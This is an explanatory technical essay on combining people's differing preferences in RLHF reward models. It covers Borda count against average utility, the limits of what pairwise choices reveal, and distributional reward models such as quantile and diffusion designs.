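Shirali and colleagues argue for average utility. They reason that adding a constant to all of one person's utilities doesn't change any of that person's choices, so it shouldn't change the ranking either. Under some technical conditions, this requirement rules out every way of combining people's utilities for one option at a time except a weighted sum, including maximising the utility of the worst-off person. But they note that Borda count also meets the requirement, because it compares each option with the others instead of using that option's utility alone. The argument therefore doesn't settle the choice between Borda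 count and average utility.

In a summarisation example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of people value a long summary at 4 and a short one at 0, another third value them the other way round, and the rest value both at 0. Everyone values a medium summary at 1. The long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, but the medium one wins on Borda count, with an average win rate of 50.3% against 49.8%. They call this promoting mediocrity, but someone who cares about equality might reasonably prefer the medium summary, since the long and short ones are each worth nothing to two-thirds of people.

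A more serious objection is that Borda count depends on which answers people compare. In another of their examples, half of the population values three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average utility. It also has the highest Borda count when the third answer makes up 2% of the answers that annotators see and the other two are equally common. If the third answer's share rises to 4%, the first answer has the highest count instead. Adding paraphrases of the third answer would have the same effect. Nobody's preferences change in either case, and collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't correct the result.

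Shirali and colleagues found a similar reversal using a Pew Research Center survey, which asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else favoured each answer. Average utility ranked "not at all likely" first, but Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. Moderately changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons changed the Borda count winner. They selected this question from many, so the example shows that the problem can occur with real opinions but not how common it is. Gölz and colleagues have a related worry about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models with a Bradley–Terry model, because it shows new and highly ranked models more often.

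Borda count can also give annotators a reason to lie. An annotator who prefers A to B and B to C can help A by claiming that C is better than B, which lowers B's average win rate. If a method instead asked people how strongly they felt, they could exaggerate. Paid annotators may have little reason to do either, but an organised group of users might.

Even a developer who wants Borda count may not get it from a reward model. The theorem allows any score for each answer, but a real reward model has to use the same features to score all of them. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025) reports that when the reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features, Bradley–Terry training can rank one answer above another even though every person prefers the second, which Borda count never does. Micha argues that when people's values really differ, developers should judge a method by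 whether it meets conditions such as respecting unanimous preferences, since there may be no shared opinion for it to estimate.

The theorem also covers only the order of the scores, while RLHF depends on the gaps between them too. Under a KL penalty, which discourages large changes, a gap of 2 between two scores changes the model more than a gap of 0.1. So even if the ranking is acceptable, the gaps may give some answers too much influence over training.

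Borda count is easier to defend if developers choose it deliberately. They could decide which answers people should compare, show every pair equally often and calculate each answer's win rate directly. The result would no longer depend on which pairs happened to be in the dataset, though a chatbot trained on it might still leave out the Pell Grant.

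## Can pairwise choices reveal the distribution of preferences?

Pairwise choices usually can't reveal the distribution of preferences. Very different distributions can produce the same win rate for every pair of options, even if the option with the highest average utility differs between them. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. To learn more, a developer has to collect something besides one choice per person, or assume something about the shape of the distribution.

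### Two towns with the same votes

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. If two populations differ in that quantity but would produce the same data, it isn't identifiable. As Saravanan and colleagues stress, a better estimator can't fix this, because the data don't contain the missing information.

In two hypothetical towns, Easton and Weston, people compare a gentle answer with a blunt one. In Easton, 66.2% of people value the gentle answer 1 unit more than the blunt one, and 33.8% value the blunt answer 3 units more. In Weston, 66.2% value the blunt answer 1 unit more, and 33.8% value the gentle answer 3 units more. The gentle answer's average advantage is −0.35 units in Easton and +0.35 in Weston.

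If everyone chooses according to the logistic curve, the gentle answer's win rate in Easton is

0.662 × 73.1% + 0.338 × 4.7% = 50%.

It is also 50% in Weston, by symmetry. If a survey records one choice from each person, its results will therefore look like a series of fair coin flips in both towns. Any method that picks the better answer in Easton from such data will pick the worse one in Weston.

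### One comparison from each person

Gölz and colleagues extended this idea to many options. They proved that with one comparison per person, no method can reliably find the option with the highest average utility, however many people take part. Shirali and colleagues also proved that anonymous preferences can't reveal the average reward in general.

The proof uses the population from the last section, in which 2.3% of people greatly value one special option, the other 97.7% slightly prefer everything else, and choices between any two options split evenly. With 100 options, there are 100 versions of this population, one for each option that could be special. All of them produce the same even splits, so no method based on these choices can identify the special option more reliably across all versions than guessing, which is right one time in 100.

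Anonymity alone doesn't cause the problem. In an older result by Caragiannis and Procaccia, which Gölz and colleagues mention, each person votes for one option with a probability equal to their utility for it. Someone who values three answers at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would vote for the first 70% of the time. The number of votes for each answer would then be an unbiased estimate of its total utility, even with one anonymous vote per person. Pairwise comparisons don't give such an estimate because the logistic curve isn't a straight line.

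A second comparison from each person adds some information. Suppose each person in the population with one special option compares that option with two others, and the two choices are independent given the person's utilities. The special option would win both times for 25.6% of people, compared with 25.0% for an ordinary option. A researcher would need roughly 23,000 people per option to detect this difference.

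Even with two or more comparisons per person, most familiar voting rules would ignore what those comparisons reveal about the distribution of preferences. Gölz and colleagues show that the same limit on average utility still applies to any rule that is no more likely than a random pick to choose an option that loses to every other option head to head. Borda count and Nash learning are both such rules. To maximise average utility, a method must sometimes choose an option that would lose every head-to-head vote, which many people would consider unfair.

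### Choosing among three answers

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, study the case where utility is a weighted sum of known features and the weights vary between people. If half the population has one set of weights and the other half has the same weights with the signs reversed, choices between any two options split evenly, just as they would if nobody cared about any of the features.

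If each person chooses once among three answers, their choices can distinguish these populations. Suppose a blunt answer has a gentleness of −1, a balanced one 0 and a gentle one +1. People who don't care about gentleness choose each answer a third of the time. If half the people have a weight of +3 on gentleness and half have −3, only 4.7% choose the balanced answer, and 47.6% choose each of the other two.

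Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem that Fox and colleagues proved in 2012. By this theorem, one choice from each person among at least three options identifies the whole distribution of weights, if the features vary enough and people's weights are unrelated to the options they see. That last condition may fail on a public chatbot, where people write their own prompts. The theorem also requires that the distribution's tails not be too heavy. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions qualify, but if the chance of a weight above x falls as 1/x², the variance is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply.

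Even if the distribution of preferences is identifiable, estimating it may take an unrealistic amount of data. Aouad and colleagues point out that the error of general estimation methods shrinks at a rate like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of observations and d is the number of features. With 10 features, halving the error at that rate would take about 1,000 times as much data.

A researcher could also reveal the distribution of preferences by having each person judge many varied pairs, then estimating each person's weights separately. But the number of pairs needed grows with the number of features. Aouad and colleagues' simulation used 2,880 features, so each person would have to judge thousands of pairs.

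Chidambaram and colleagues compared choices between two options with choices among three, using simulated people who each had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each person made one choice, and an algorithm sorted people into groups and trained a model for each group. Moving from two options to three raised accuracy on the opposed personalities from 52% and 55% to 58% for both, and lowered it on the third personality from 65% to 63%. Models trained with the true personalities known reached 71% to 77%, so the extra option recovered only part of the missing information.

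Pairwise choices can be enough to estimate only the average weight, because the win rate depends mainly on the average when two answers are almost alike. Suppose the utilities in Easton and Weston are weights on gentleness, and two answers differ by only 0.1 units of it. The gentler answer then wins 49.1% of the time in Easton and 50.9% in Weston, which correctly indicates whether each average weight is positive or negative. When the answers are 2 units apart, the gentler one wins 58% of the time in Easton and 42% in Weston, which indicates the wrong sign for both averages.

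Using such close pairs requires a lot of data, because a lean of 0.9 percentage points takes about 13,000 comparisons to detect. It also requires the same weights to apply to small and large differences, and annotators may not notice small ones at all. Gölz and colleagues' impossibility result still holds because it allows each person to have any utility for each option, with no shared features connecting the options.

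### Symmetry and the sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues' sign estimator needs no extra data, but it assumes that people's utilities vary symmetrically around the average. This means that for everyone who likes an answer more than average by some amount, someone else likes it less than average by the same amount.

Suppose two answers have the same average utility and preferences between them are distributed symmetrically. Someone who prefers the first by e units chooses it with probability L(e), where L is the logistic curve. Someone who prefers the second by e units chooses the first with probability L(−e), which equals 1 − L(e). Symmetry makes these two kinds of people equally common, so the first answer's win rate across the population is 50%. If everyone's utility for the first answer rises a little, each person becomes more likely to choose it, and its win rate rises above 50%. Under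 symmetry, the majority therefore always prefers the answer with the higher average utility.

The sign estimator trains a reward model to agree with the majority on as many comparisons as possible. Standard Bradley–Terry training also fits the size of each win rate, and when no single set of scores can match them all, it finds the scores that fit best overall. In the last section's example with three answers, those scores put A first, although B had the highest average utility. The sign estimator would rank B first, because B wins most of its comparisons with each of the other answers.

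The method recovers the order of the options but not the sizes of the gaps between them. When utility is a weighted sum of features, it recovers the average weights up to a common multiple, and adjusting the strength of the KL penalty can compensate for that unknown multiple. Its error bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes eight times as much data, rather than the usual four times. Finding the exact solution is computationally hard, so Aouad and colleagues replace the count of mistakes with a smooth curve that they gradually steepen during training.

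In the simulation from the last section, the sign estimator cut the angular error from 63° to 41° and disagreement with average utility from 12% to 8%. The preferences of the personas, or "digital twins", weren't exactly symmetric, so the method can tolerate some asymmetry. But two personas' chances of choosing a given answer typically differed by only about 10 percentage points, so this was a mild test. The estimator's advantage grew when the researchers artificially increased the differences between personas.

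The sign estimator fails when the asymmetry is severe. In the last section's 70/30 population, with utilities of +1 and −10, the average is −2.3. The majority's deviations from it are +3.3 and the minority's are −7.7, so the distribution is far from symmetric. The option still wins 51.2% of comparisons, so the estimator prefers it, just as Bradley–Terry does. More data would make this error more likely, and after a million comparisons the estimator would almost certainly choose the wrong option.

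Symmetry also has to hold for the difference between two answers, although Aouad and colleagues state the condition for one answer at a time. Suppose three equally large groups value answer A at −1, 0 and 1, and answer B at 0, 1 and −1, respectively. The utilities of each answer average 0 and are symmetrically distributed. But the differences, A minus B, are −1, −1 and 2, and A wins only 47% of comparisons. If everyone valued A slightly more, A would have the higher average utility and still lose most comparisons. A normal distribution of feature weights rules this out, because the difference between any two answers then also has a symmetric distribution.

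One choice per person can't confirm symmetry, but it can sometimes rule it out. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the three averages can't be consistent with all three votes, so at least one of the differences must be asymmetric.

### Asking the same person again

In Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, each person makes the same comparison several times, and no assumption about the shape of the distribution is necessary. A person's win rate p then gives their utility difference, which is

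log(p/(1 − p)) / s,

where s measures how sharply choices respond to utility. They assume that s is known and the same for everyone.

Two choices per person are still not enough to distinguish Easton from Weston. In both towns, 35.5% of people choose the gentle answer twice, 35.5% choose the blunt answer twice, and the rest choose each once. When each person chooses three times, the share who choose the gentle answer every time is 25.9% in Easton and 30.5% in Weston. About 1,000 people choosing three times each would be enough to tell the towns apart with reasonable confidence.

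Aiyer and Shao show that estimating each person's utility difference and averaging the results can give an answer that is too low. Utilities in their model lie between 0 and 1, so a difference can't exceed 1, and the method cuts off any estimate above that. If someone's true difference is 1, chance can therefore make the estimate too low but never too high. The resulting error in the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of times each person is asked, and adding more people doesn't correct it. In the worst case, if the gap in average utility between two options is half as large, each person must be asked four times as often.

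They fix this with harmonic numbers, which are sums of the form H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, with H₀ = 0. If someone chooses the gentle answer W times out of d, the estimate of their utility difference is

(H_W − H_(d−W)) / s.

For example, if s is 1 and a person makes three choices, the estimate is 1.83 if all three are gentle, 0.5 if two are, −0.5 if one is and −1.83 if none are. Unlike the logarithm of the odds, the estimate stays finite when someone always gives the same answer.

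The formula works because the log-odds equal an infinite series,

log(p/(1 − p)) = (p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …,

where q is 1 − p. On average, the harmonic formula gives exactly the first d terms. If s and the true difference are both 1, its average is 0.46 with one answer, 0.82 with three and 0.99 with ten. The missing terms shrink exponentially, so halving the gap between two options adds only about two repeats. The number of people still has to quadruple.

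Aiyer and Shao also prove that no method can avoid this logarithmic growth. The probability of any sequence of d answers is a polynomial in p of degree d or less, so it depends only on the averages of p, p² and so on up to the dth power. If two populations have the same averages for all these powers, d answers per person will have the same distribution in both. But log(p/(1 − p)) isn't a polynomial, so its average can still differ between them. Easton and Weston have the same averages of p and p², which is why two answers per person aren't enough to tell them apart.

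The exponential improvement can be slow when preferences are strong. Getting the average estimate within 0.01 of a true difference of 1 takes about ten repeats if s is 1 and about 200 if s is 4.6, which means a person chooses the worst option over the best 1% of the time. In the 70/30 population, where s is effectively 10, the average estimate has the right sign from four repeats onwards, but after ten it is still about −0.2, while the true value is −2.3. Someone with a preference of −10 almost never chooses the option, so a few answers can't show whether their preference is −5 or −10.

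Most people wouldn't need to answer many times. Another version of the method draws a random number of comparisons for each person and gives extra weight to the later terms of the series because few people reach them. In Aiyer and Shao's simulations, this took between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person and task on average, although a few people had to answer many more times. Developers would still have to change how they collect data to get repeated answers. An early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each, and those votes weren't repeats of one comparison.

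Memory is a bigger obstacle, because the method requires a person's answers to be independent. If everybody remembers their first answer and repeats it, the harmonic estimate multiplies the result of a one-answer survey by a constant, so Easton and Weston would look identical again after any number of repeats. Researchers could leave time between repeats or ask about reworded answers, but people might change their minds in the meantime or react to the new wording.

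### Response times

How long people take to choose may also reveal how strongly they feel. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decisions in psychology. In this model, a person adds up noisy evidence about two answers, starting from 0. They choose the first answer if the total reaches +b before −b, and the second if it reaches −b first. The total drifts at an average speed equal to the person's utility difference, so strong preferences tend to produce quick choices. Without the response times, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry choice probabilities.

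The method counts each choice as +1 or −1, multiplies it by a weight that depends on how long the choice took, and averages over everyone. If b is 1, a choice after 0.25 units of time has a weight of 3, one after 0.5 a weight of 1, and one after 2 a weight of almost 0. Echenique and colleagues prove that with the right weights, the expected result is the average utility difference, however preferences are distributed across people. One choice from each anonymous person is then enough. Weston's strong minority would choose quickly and count for more, so the average would favour the gentle answer.

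The method requires b to be the same for everyone. A careful person has a higher b and takes longer, so the method would underestimate how much they care, while a hasty person would seem to have strong preferences. The method estimates b from the fastest responses, so developers don't need to know it in advance, but accidental clicks could distort the estimate.

Reading time is another difficulty, because the basic model measures time from the start of the decision, but annotators may spend minutes reading two long answers and seconds choosing between them. Echenique and colleagues discuss an adjustment for time spent on things other than deciding. They tested the method on synthetic data and on choices between less money sooner and more money later, where it avoided the persistent error of a method that used choices alone. Standard datasets for training language models don't yet record response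 times, so nobody knows how well it would work on them.

### Two thresholds for each answer

In their *Variance-aware* paper, Fang and colleagues train a reward model that gives each answer a mean utility μ and a standard deviation σ, and they assume that utilities are normally distributed. As in Thurstone's model, the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the gap between their means relative to their combined spread. These probabilities stay the same if we add 5 to every mean, or if we double every mean and standard deviation. Pairwise comparisons therefore can't determine the scale's zero point or unit.

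Fang and colleagues add anchors, which are judgments of whether a single answer passes a fixed standard. Two are enough. Suppose the lower threshold is −1 and the higher one is 1, and an answer passes them with probability 0.9 and 0.3. In a normal distribution, 90% of values lie above a point 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, and 30% lie above a point 0.52 standard deviations above it. The thresholds are 2 units apart, so

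σ = 2/(1.28 + 0.52) = 1.11 and μ = −1 + 1.28 × 1.11 = 0.42.

The estimated mean depends heavily on the assumption that values are normally distributed. If 10% of people valued the answer at −10, 60% at 0 and 30% at 2, it would pass each of the two thresholds as often as under the normal distribution, but its mean would be −0.4. We couldn't detect the mistake with only two thresholds, because some normal distribution always fits two pass rates exactly. A third threshold would at least let us test the shape.

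Human anchors would also require people to mean the same thing by "acceptable" or "excellent". Fang and colleagues mostly don't ask people for these judgments. Because preference datasets rarely include them, the researchers calculate one score for each answer, using either another reward model or a weighted sum of quality ratings from a language model or human annotators. They then set the two thresholds at matching points near the bottom and top of the range of scores, and label each answer by which thresholds it passes.

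The model is trained to predict both these labels and the share of annotators who preferred each answer. In simulations where the assumptions held, it recovered both means and variances. Fang and colleagues also tested it on four datasets with divided preferences (MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM). They report that it predicted preferences better than other reward models and gave better results when used to train a language model or choose the best of several answers.

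These results suggest that labels from another model are informative about quality but are poor substitutes for human anchors when the aim is to measure disagreement. If 90% of people find an answer acceptable and 10% find it offensive, a single score marks it as acceptable, and the anchor data contain no record of the 10%. The variance that the reward model learns from such labels reflects how much scores differ among answers the model treats as similar, rather than how much people differ about one answer. The split votes still provide some information about people, but the anchors set the scale. If the outside reward model was trained on pooled comparisons, it may already rank answers by something closer to Borda count than to average utility.

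Developers could test the predicted pass rates directly by asking several people whether each of a few hundred answers passes the two standards, then comparing the predictions with the real rates.

### What each method assumes

| Method | Extra data | Main assumption | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign estimator | None | Differences between people are symmetric | The order of options by average utility |
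| Choices among three options | A third option in each choice | Utility is a weighted sum of known features | The whole distribution of weights |
| Repeated comparisons | Several independent answers per person | Everyone's choices have the same, known amount of noise | Average utility differences, with an error that shrinks with more repeats |
| Response times | The time each choice took | Everyone has the same decision threshold b | Average utility differences |
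| Anchors | Two pass-or-fail judgments of an answer | Utilities are normal, and thresholds mean the same to everyone | A mean and a standard deviation for each answer |

Repeated comparisons are the most direct way to deal with skewed preferences, provided that people's answers are independent. They could also help developers decide whether the cheaper sign estimator is safe. If a few thousand annotators judged a sample of pairs three times, the developer could look for pairs where the harmonic estimate and the majority's choice point in opposite directions. Such pairs would suggest that preferences in the population aren't symmetric.

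All five methods put people on a common scale by assumption. Even repeated comparisons can't show whether Easton's minority cares more than the majority or just chooses more consistently. Response times could reveal that some people are more cautious than others, but they couldn't distinguish someone with clearer evidence from someone with stronger preferences. A developer who wants to maximise average utility therefore has to decide whether to count consistency as strength of preference.

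## How can a reward model predict a distribution instead of one score?

A reward model can predict a distribution if developers replace its single output with several numbers that describe a curve, or with a procedure that generates random scores. Some designs allow only one bell curve per answer, while others allow any shape. But even a flexible design can't recover information missing from its training data, and it is often unclear what the predicted spread represents.

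### A mean and a variance

Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced distributional preference learning in 2023 to deal with hidden context, such as the annotator's identity. In the simplest version, the reward model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer and treats its utility as normally distributed. Answer A then beats answer B with probability

Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) ),

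and training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the observed choice. This is Thurstone's formula without the correlation, but the spread now includes differences between people.

A reward model can learn about an answer's spread from its results against different opponents. Suppose two other answers have means of −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. An answer with a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation would beat the weaker one 92% of the time and the stronger one 8% of the time. If its standard deviation were 4, it would beat them 60% and 40% of the time. The comparisons still can't determine the zero point or unit of the scale, which is why some later models add anchors.

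The normal curve has one peak, so it can't represent two opposing groups. The formula also treats the utilities of the two answers as independent. Suppose half of people love gentle answers and half hate them, but everyone finds gentle answer A slightly better than gentle answer B. If people choose consistently, A should win nearly every time. But if the model gave both answers their true, wide spreads, it would predict a win rate of barely over 50%. To fit the choices, it has to shrink the spreads, which hides the disagreement about gentleness.

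Siththaranjan and colleagues tested whether the method could detect hidden context in data from Anthropic. Annotators had judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, but the reward model didn't know which. The researchers calculated

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within answers),

so a lower r² means that hidden context explains more of the variation. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for both together.

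The drop shows that the method detected the mixture. However, a version that used categories instead of a normal curve gave r² values of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 on the same data. An r² of 0.53 could therefore come from mixed data under one design and unmixed data under the other, so r² is useful mainly for comparing datasets with the same model.

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, later used a separate normal curve for each attribute of an answer. These curves can show that opinions vary more about one attribute than another, but each curve still has a single peak.

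### Categories

The categorical version of distributional preference learning divides the utility scale into evenly spaced values and predicts a probability for each, so the predicted distribution can have several peaks. The chance that A beats B is the total probability of all combinations in which A has the higher value, plus half the probability of a tie.

Choices may not determine where those peaks belong. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time. Perhaps everyone puts B in the middle, while 60% put A at the top and 40% put it at the bottom. Or perhaps everyone puts A in the middle, while 60% put B at the bottom and 40% put it at the top. Both explanations fit the 60% exactly, but A divides people in the first and B divides them in the second. Comparisons with other answers can narrow the possibilities but generally don't leave only one.

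*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses a similar design, in which a language model assigns a probability to each rating on a scale. According to the paper, this distribution can capture disagreement between annotators because it can have several peaks. But the paper's analysis shows that training on each comparison pushes the chosen answer towards the highest rating and the rejected one towards the lowest. An optional step labels answers as good, normal or bad and concentrates each answer's probability in the matching part of the scale. This gives the ratings a more absolute meaning, but it would suppress a second peak if some people found a "good" answer terrible.

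Direct ratings remove the need to infer a distribution from choices. The reward model in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modelling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) predicts what share of people would put an answer in each of six categories. The categories run from "helpful and harmless" to "not helpful and harmful", with rewards of 1, 0.5, −1, −1, −1.5 and −3.

They trained it with an optimal-transport loss, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. Suppose 90% of people choose the first category and 10% choose the second. A model that puts the 10% in the third category instead has a loss of 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15, and one that puts it in the sixth has a loss of 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for categories, would be the same for both mistakes.

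The distances depend on the rewards the researchers chose. "Not helpful but harmless" and "helpful but harmful" both have a reward of −1, so the model isn't penalized for confusing them, although a developer would surely want to distinguish them.

Li and colleagues had no real crowd data, so they asked a commercial language model to play people with different backgrounds. The spread their reward model learned therefore comes from simulated disagreement.

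### Quantiles

A quantile is a value with a given share of a distribution below it; the median is the 0.5 quantile. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) predicts 19 quantiles, from 0.05 to 0.95, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness and truthfulness. To estimate the 0.9 quantile, training multiplies the error by 0.9 when the prediction is below the actual rating and by 0.1 when it is above. The average loss is lowest when about nine ratings fall below the prediction for every one above. This method does not assume that ratings follow a normal distribution.

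Dorka fits the quantiles separately, so they can cross. For example, the model might predict that 60% of ratings are below 0.70 but 65% are below 0.66, which is impossible. Sorting the predictions would restore the order but wouldn't make them accurate. The quantile grid also doesn't show how bad the lowest 5% of ratings are.

The model also has a gating network, which sets each attribute's weight based on the prompt. The model then uses these weights to average the attributes' quantiles. Dorka calls the result a mixture distribution, but averaging quantiles can remove peaks that a mixture would have. If every helpfulness rating is 0.9, every safety rating is 0.1, and the weights are equal, a mixture would have peaks at 0.1 and 0.9, but the averaged quantiles would all be 0.5.

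Dorka's quantile model scored 91.2% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models rate the better of two answers higher. ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts one number per attribute, scored 90.8%. Dorka suspects that the quantile model handles conflicting annotations better, but the experiment didn't test this. RewardBench uses only the mean of the predicted distribution, and Dorka leaves for future work training on several people's conflicting labels for the same answer.

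### Diffusion

The diffusion reward model that Wang and colleagues published in September 2026 turns random noise into a list of ratings, using a technique from image generators, which learn to turn noise into pictures. This approach doesn't require assuming that the distribution belongs to a particular family of shapes.

A frozen language model, meaning one that training doesn't change, first turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers. In training, the method adds noise to the answer's known ratings r₀:

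r_t = √ᾱ_t × r₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) × ε.

The noise ε is normally distributed, and ᾱ_t falls towards zero as the step number t rises, so later steps contain more noise and less of the rating. A small network learns to predict ε from the noisy ratings, the step number and the frozen model's numbers. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction.

To score a new answer, the model starts with pure noise and removes part of the noise it predicts in each of ten steps. It does this 32 times from different starting points. The 32 results form a histogram, and their average can serve as an ordinary reward. Scoring takes about 1.6 times as long as with the scalar reward model that supplied the frozen part.

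Suppose similar answers received ratings of 0 and 1 equally often in training. With a lot of noise, a value could have come from either rating, so the network's best estimate is 0.5. With little noise, a value of 0.9 almost certainly came from 1. Different starting points therefore end up near 0 or near 1 as the noise is removed. A network trained to predict the rating directly by minimising squared error would give 0.5 every time.

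The samples don't exactly follow the distribution the network has learned, because Wang and colleagues exaggerate the influence of the text. At every step, they take the difference between the noise predictions with and without the text and multiply it by 7. A multiplier of 1 would sample from the learned distribution, apart from the error of using only ten steps, but it lowered the score on the benchmark RewardBench v2 from 65.6 to 57.6. With the multiplier at 7, using 50 steps instead of ten lowered the score to 51.3. The best settings for ranking answers may not be the best for describing disagreement.

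### Does the diffusion model predict better?

Wang and colleagues compared their diffusion model with ArmoRM, Dorka's quantile model and FsfairX, the scalar reward model that supplied the frozen part of their model. The table gives the average of six scores from five benchmarks, and the average without RMB, the benchmark on which the diffusion model did best.

| Reward model | Output for each answer | Average of six scores | Average without RMB |
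|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | One number per attribute | 62.3 | 61.9 |
| FsfairX | One number | 64.3 | 63.1 |
| Quantile model | 19 quantiles per attribute | 64.1 | 64.7 |
| Diffusion model | 32 random samples | 66.2 | 63.9 |

They say that only the output stage differs in the comparison with ArmoRM and the quantile model, but the quantile model also has a different underlying language model and used different preference comparisons to train its gating network. Both details are listed on Dorka's release page for the model's second version, which is the one they used.

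The RMB results may not be comparable either. RMB includes both pairwise comparisons and harder tests with several answers, and the diffusion model's score of 78.0 covers only the pairwise part. ArmoRM's score of 64.6 may cover both parts, because *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports the same figure for RMB without limiting it to pairwise comparisons. If so, the fairer score for the diffusion model is about 71, which would reduce its overall average to about 65. The diffusion model would still beat ArmoRM, but by less.

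These benchmarks test only whether the model prefers the right answer. To test the predicted distributions, Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer2 answers that several people had rated from 0 to 4. They compared the ratings with the model's samples and with simpler predictions, including one that predicted the same overall distribution of ratings for every answer.

For helpfulness, the diffusion model was closer to the human ratings on all three measures of distance. Its transport distance, for example, was 0.80, compared with 1.03 for the overall distribution. For correctness, it again had the lowest transport distance, but the overall distribution did slightly better on the other two measures. The test didn't include a model that predicted a separate mean and variance for each answer, so it doesn't show that the diffusion model describes disagreement better than a normal curve would.

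With so few ratings per answer, even a perfect prediction would look somewhat wrong. If opinion is evenly split between two ratings and three people respond, the result can only be 3–0 or 2–1.

The model predicted separate peaks more often when people disagreed. For helpfulness, it did so for 37.6% of answers whose ratings differed by at most one point, 55.5% of those whose ratings differed by two or more, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. But separate peaks are only weak evidence of disagreement about any particular answer. About 53% of the answers with predicted separate peaks had ratings at least two points apart, compared with 43% of all answers. Some of the remaining 47% may also divide people, because a sample of three to five raters can miss a minority view.

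### Can chosen and rejected labels teach several peaks?

Wang and colleagues also trained a version on 273,000 pairs that recorded only which answer was chosen. Diffusion adds noise to a number, and these pairs had none, so they made up targets of +0.5 for every chosen answer and −0.5 for every rejected one, whether the preference was slight or overwhelming.

Several peaks could then arise if similar answers were sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected. If answers like a given one were chosen 70% of the time, it would have 70% of its samples in a peak at +0.5 and the rest in a peak at −0.5. The average would be 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2, which is the win rate minus 0.5. The positions of the peaks were fixed in advance, and their heights only reflect the win rate.

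Such peaks wouldn't necessarily mean that people disagree, because an answer that everyone considers average can have the same win rate as one that divides people. If each won half of its comparisons, both would get equal peaks at +0.5 and −0.5.

This calculation covers only the denoising part of training. The researchers also added a Bradley–Terry loss to keep chosen answers above rejected ones, which discourages spread. Suppose half of the noisy estimates give the chosen answer a 0.9 probability of winning and the other half give it 0.1. The average probability is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.69. But the method calculates the loss for each estimate separately and then averages the losses, which gives 1.20. If every estimate gave 0.5 instead, the loss would fall to 0.69 and the average probability would stay the same.

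The preference-only version scored 65.8 on the benchmarks, nearly the same as the version trained on ratings. Only the ratings version was compared with repeated human ratings, so there is no similar evidence that the preference-only version's peaks reflect human disagreement.

### What does the predicted spread mean?

A reward model may predict a wide distribution for several reasons, and a developer would respond differently to each. Take an answer about assisted dying. People may disagree about the answer, or the same people may change their minds. The answer may be accurate but unkind, so that different attributes get different scores. Or the training data may contain too few similar answers for the model to score it reliably.

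Researchers often distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain with unlimited data of the same kind, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data. Choice noise and disagreement between people are both aleatoric, so this distinction doesn't tell them apart. Distributional preference learning also combines them, because Siththaranjan and colleagues count an annotator's momentary errors as hidden context.

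*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty-aware reward models, uses the spread to represent uncertainty about the reward estimate rather than disagreement among people. It assumes one true reward under the Bradley–Terry model and puts upper and lower bounds around the estimate. With unlimited data, these bounds should meet even if people disagree. If 60% prefer the gentle answer, the estimated score difference would settle at 0.41 with no uncertainty left, while a distributional model could still predict a wide spread.

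Lou and colleagues try to measure variation in human preferences separately from the model's own uncertainty. Each of their models predicts the variation, and differences between several models' predictions indicate how uncertain the models are. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* instead uses one distribution to represent both the model's confidence and disagreement between annotators, so a wide distribution could mean low confidence or disagreement.

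The diffusion model's 19 attributes include helpfulness, verbosity and complexity. If a developer pooled the scores for all of them, the distribution of an answer's scores could have several peaks even if everyone agreed about every attribute.

| Possible cause of the spread | How a developer could check |
|---|---|
| People disagree | Ask several people to judge the same answer |
| Individuals are inconsistent | Ask the same people again |
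| Attributes receive different scores | Look at the distribution for each attribute |
| The model lacks relevant data | Train several models on different samples of the data and compare their predictions |

### Using the distribution

Most training algorithms need one reward per answer, so developers have to summarise the distribution. The simplest summary is the mean, which Li and colleagues use. Wang and colleagues also used it when they trained a language model with the diffusion reward. The model scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a chatbot test judged by GPT-4.1, compared with 73.6 after training with FsfairX and 71.5 with ArmoRM. The training algorithm received only an average over all 32 samples and 19 attributes, so the improvement cannot be due to the language model learning which answers were divisive.

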